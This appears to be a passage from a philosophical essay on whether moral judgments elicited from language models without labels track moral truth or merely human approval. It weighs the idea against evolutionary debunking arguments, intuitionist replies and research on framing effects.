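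This method can recover facts that human judges miss. Wen and colleagues gave a model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and it picked out the man's post 80% of the time. Five human judges managed about 60%. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answers could be checked without relying on the judges. A model trained on human text can evidently outdo human labellers when the text contains evidence of the fact they are judging.

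Alizadeh and colleagues report that the method also raised accuracy on the commonsense part of ETHICS, from 65% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% for a small Mistral model. On the utilitarian part, the same two models reached only 60%. For three of the four models, training on the model's own labels for everyday moral claims gave slightly better results than training on human labels.

But a better score still means closer agreement with human labels. The everyday claims come from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments by paid online workers. Its creators released it as a record of what the participants thought, not as a standard of what is right. If a model avoided a mistake that most of these workers made, its score would fall. So the method shows that base models contain a good deal of information about moral opinion, and that this information can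 be extracted without anyone supplying the opinions again. It cannot show that the extracted judgments are truer than the opinions.

A third benchmark uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its standard. It contains 8,094 statements attributing rights from the Declaration to particular groups, and any denial counts as an error. The error rate was about 12% for base models, 10% for chat models and 4% with the label-free method. The Declaration may well be a better guide to moral truth than the average online worker, but it is still a product of human approval. Models also made fewer errors when the statements said that a group *should* have a right than when they said that it *has* one, so some of the denials counted as errors may be accurate, because the groups lack the right in practice.

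The label-free method also finds only what is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked the model which poems were better. The model did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

A method meant to elicit one concept from a model can pick up a more prominent one instead, even when the model is familiar with the first. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods on public statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When they asked for factual correctness, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning more closely than correctness. They also mixed solutions to maths problems with political value claims, and the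 methods' confidence was about as high on the value claims as on the maths.

If labels meant to track factual correctness can follow political leaning instead, labels meant to track wrongness could easily follow approval where the two differ. People who write about an act often say whether they approve of it, so labels that followed approval would be easy to predict and would contain few simple contradictions.

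### The same challenge for people

The history of human moral judgment also raises doubts about whether it tracks moral truth. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has thoroughly shaped what people value. Most people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who helps them deserves help in return. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. Street thinks evolution influenced these judgments indirectly, by shaping more basic inclinations, some of which chimpanzees seem to have as well.

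Sharon Street defines realists as people who think that some truths about value hold regardless of the attitudes anyone has or would have on reflection. She asks them whether natural selection is related to those truths, and she thinks that either answer causes trouble for realism.

Suppose moral realists answer that the evolutionary forces that shaped our values have no relation to moral truth. Trusting our values would then be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Street argues that reflection can't correct our values, because people can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments, which have the same origin. Internal Coherence Maximization has the same limitation, since it tests a model's labels only against the model's other labels.

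Moral realists could instead answer that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one explains more. On that hypothesis, feeling obliged to return a favour made our ancestors cooperate, much as a reflex makes a hand draw back from a hot surface, and the feeling was useful whether or not the obligation was real.

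Dogramaci (2022) argues that, as far as philosophy can show, evolution can explain moral reliability as well as it can explain perceptual reliability. Perception seems different because an ancestor who misjudged the distance to a cliff edge might fall over it, so selection favoured accuracy. Dogramaci argues that this contrast with morality is an illusion.

Street's argument fits language models even better than it fits people. She admits that her evolutionary story is speculative, whereas developers know that they trained a base model only to predict text. This training rewards the model for predicting condemnation whether or not the condemnation is deserved.

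Street concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes. If she is right, a model that tracked what people would approve of on reflection could be tracking wrongness. The 20% of acts that people misjudge in the earlier example would then be acts they would change their minds about. Moral realists can't give this reply, because they hold that moral truths don't depend on our attitudes.

### Two realist replies

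David Enoch thinks that realists must explain why people's moral judgments and the moral truths tend to match, given that neither produces the other. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, he appeals to a pre-established harmony. As Björnsson and Francén Olinder summarise his explanation in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, survival is good, as are many things that promote it, and selection favoured creatures who believed that these things were good. Survival is therefore a third factor that links the beliefs to the truths, although the truths never caused the beliefs.

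One could extend this explanation to a model. Relief from suffering is good, people tend to approve of it, and training makes a model's moral direction follow what people approve of. The direction's readings would then match the moral truth even though wrongness caused nothing in the model.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder accept that Enoch's story explains the match, but they think such an explanation is too easy to give. Whatever causes people to hold their moral beliefs, anyone who assumes those beliefs are true can use it to explain why they match the truth. A slaveholder could reason that slavery is good, that his upbringing led him to think so, and that his upbringing therefore guided him well. They add that on Enoch's view people would find a judgment just as plausible if it were false, so its plausibility cannot indicate that it is true. The same objection applies to a moral direction,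 since it is hard to see how a reading could be evidence of wrongness if wrongness plays no part in explaining the reading.

In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane argues that an evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs gives us no reason to doubt that they are *sensitive* or *safe*. Our beliefs are sensitive if we would not have held them had they been false, and safe if we could not easily have held false ones.

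Most philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary. If torture for fun could not have been permissible, there is no possible situation in which it is permissible and people still believe that it is wrong, so the belief counts as sensitive on the standard definition. It would be unsafe only if people could easily have believed something else about torture. But debunkers often suggest that evolution made such beliefs more or less inevitable, so a stronger debunking explanation can make the belief safer.

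This reply relies on Modal Security, a principle that Clarke-Doane and Baras set out at length in *Modal Security* (2019). It holds that information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. *Debunking epistemic achievement and undermining defeat* (2022) rejects the principle. If knowledge is an achievement reached through a person's own ability, then learning that ability had nothing to do with a belief can undermine it, however safe it is. Bealer's creature with the planted guesses suggests why, since it could hardly go wrong as long as its benefactors kept helping it, but it deserves no credit for being right.

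Researchers could test the safety of a model's readings by training many models on different samples of text and seeing which readings change. A similar experiment is hardly possible with human evolution. Almost any large body of human writing condemns cruelty for fun, so a model could not easily have come to approve of it. Its reading for eating meat might well change with a different mixture of sources. If so, that reading would be unsafe even if it were true.

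### Understanding instead of causal contact

Non-naturalists generally don't think that moral facts cause anything, so they need a non-causal explanation of how an intuition can be a source of knowledge. Robert Audi's explanation, in *The Good in the Right* (2004), is that some truths are self-evident, meaning that adequately understanding them is enough to justify believing them. Such truths need not be obvious. One of his examples is that if there have never been siblings, there have never been first cousins. Most people have to think for a moment to see this, but they don't need evidence about actual families. Audi thinks that some moral principles are self-evident in the same way, including Ross's principles about promises and injuries.

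The two-link chain leaves out that people pass on concepts as well as verdicts. In the cousins example, someone may have learned the words "sibling" and "cousin" entirely from other people, but she isn't relying on anyone's word when she sees that the claim is true. Someone who has mastered a concept may also be able to correct the verdicts from which she learned it. For example, an abolitionist who grew up among slaveholders learned the word "wrong" from them but came to apply it to slavery.

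Bealer's account of intuition has a similar basis. He thinks that fully possessing a concept involves having true intuitions about it when one is thinking well. He imagines a woman who starts calling pentagons, octagons and other many-sided figures "multigons" and has never considered whether a triangle is a multigon. If she fully understands her concept, she will get the answer right when the question comes up.

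Adequate understanding of a claim, in Audi's sense, includes being able to apply it to a wide range of cases, see some of its implications and distinguish it from similar claims. Models' written answers often show these abilities, and Lazar thinks the best models almost always answer moral questions more sensibly than most people would. But good answers show at most that the model as a whole has these abilities. A moral direction could be a counterpart of an intuition in Audi's sense only if its readings depended on them.

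A version of Bealer's example would test for part of this. Researchers could remove every discussion of inheritance from a small model's training text, extract a moral direction from other topics, and see how it classifies the case of a man who hides his mother's will from his sister. If the direction classified such cases correctly, the model would be extending a concept beyond the verdicts it had learned from. But the concept might still be disapproval, since someone who understands disapproval well can predict how people would react to cases they have never discussed.

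A person who understands wrongness can see that universal approval of torturing prisoners would not make it right, even though nobody would then disapprove of it. Stories about wrongs that people approve of can therefore test whether a direction's readings follow wrongness rather than disapproval. But on Bealer's account, fully possessing the concept of wrongness partly consists in having true intuitions about it, so nobody can first establish that a model fully possesses the concept and then infer that its readings are true.

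### Framing effects

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that people's moral intuitions can be trusted without independent confirmation either. His argument in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008) is based on evidence that the intuitions change with the wording of cases and the order in which people consider them. In the best-known study of wording, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600, and to choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. 72% chose the certain outcome when it was described as saving 200 people, compared with 22% when it was described as 400 people dying.

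Wording can't change which programme is right, so many of these people must have been mistaken under one description or the other. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that nobody should trust a moral intuition without independent reason to think it reliable. If he is right, intuitionists are wrong to say that some moral beliefs need no such support.

In her reply, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), Joanna Demaree-Cotton accepts that framing causes errors but asks how many. If 70% of people approve of an act under one wording and 50% under another, the wording may have changed as few as 20% of people's answers. In the studies she reviewed, on average about 80% of judgments would have been the same under either wording.

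A little arithmetic connects this to accuracy. Let *d* be the share of people whose verdict depends on the wording. Each of them is wrong under exactly one of the two wordings, so if both wordings are equally common,

share of judgments that are wrong ≥ *d*/2

If *d* is 20%, framing guarantees an error rate of at least 10%, so intuitions could still be right 90% of the time. In the disease example, *d* is at least 50%, so the error rate is at least 25%. Demaree-Cotton therefore has a good reply to the claim that framing makes moral intuitions generally unreliable. But the reply sets no lower limit on accuracy, because a false verdict can stay the same under every framing. For example, a slaveholder who approves of slavery however it is described adds nothing to *d*.

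Measuring *d* is easier in a model than in people. A person who has answered one version of a question may remember it when she reads the other, so psychologists often give the versions to different groups and can only infer how many people would have changed their answers. Researchers can run a model on each version with no memory of the other and count the changed answers directly.

The limited evidence available makes models look worse than people. Rephrasing alone made Xu and colleagues' probes less stable, and in Saim and Jiang's study, emotional phrases swayed small models but not people. Konrad and colleagues found a large effect, but it is weaker evidence against models because their stories also differed in morally relevant facts. None of these studies reports *d* for a moral direction in a large recent model, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than they suggest.

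### Are models worse placed than people?

People also learn much of their morality from what others tell them. If this doesn't stop their moral seemings from tracking moral truth, learning from text may not stop a model's states from tracking it either. In the earlier example, a child who learned her community's verdicts with 95% accuracy and never questioned them would also be right on 77% of acts.

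A child in a slaveholding family may hear only one side, while a model's training text can include abolitionists, later historians and the memoirs of people who escaped. This helps only if the direction gives weight to the better sources, which predicting text does not require. A child can stop believing her uncle once she discovers that he lies, but a base model is trained to predict his next remark whether or not it is true, so its training does not similarly lead it to discount what he says. Later training can favour some sources over others, but then the developers and their raters play the role of the child's parents, and they have blind spots too.

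Children also have evidence that doesn't come from testimony. A child who has been pushed off a swing knows what it is like. The children in Turiel's studies gave this sort of reason when they said that pushing was wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Such experience could help a person disagree with her community specifically on the acts it gets wrong.

A language model can't learn about harm from childhood injuries of its own, but human text describes harm as well as judging it. Slaveholders' advertisements for people who had escaped often described those people's scars. The advertisements record suffering without condemning it, so a model could learn from them what slavery did to people even if every writer in its training text approved of slavery. A non-naturalist can welcome this point, because even if wrongness itself causes nothing, the injuries and deceptions that make acts wrong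 do have effects, some of which appear in text.

However, knowing the facts about suffering is not enough. The slaveholders knew about the scars, but they either lacked the judgment that the scars counted against what they were doing or ignored it. A model could learn that judgment from what its sources wrote about injuries to people they cared about, and apply it to people they did not care about. Reformers have often argued this way, and a model that did the same would arguably be as well placed as they were to track moral truth. Nobody has shown that a moral direction works like this, so the parity claim is so far plausible only when the model is compared with people who accept what they were taught.
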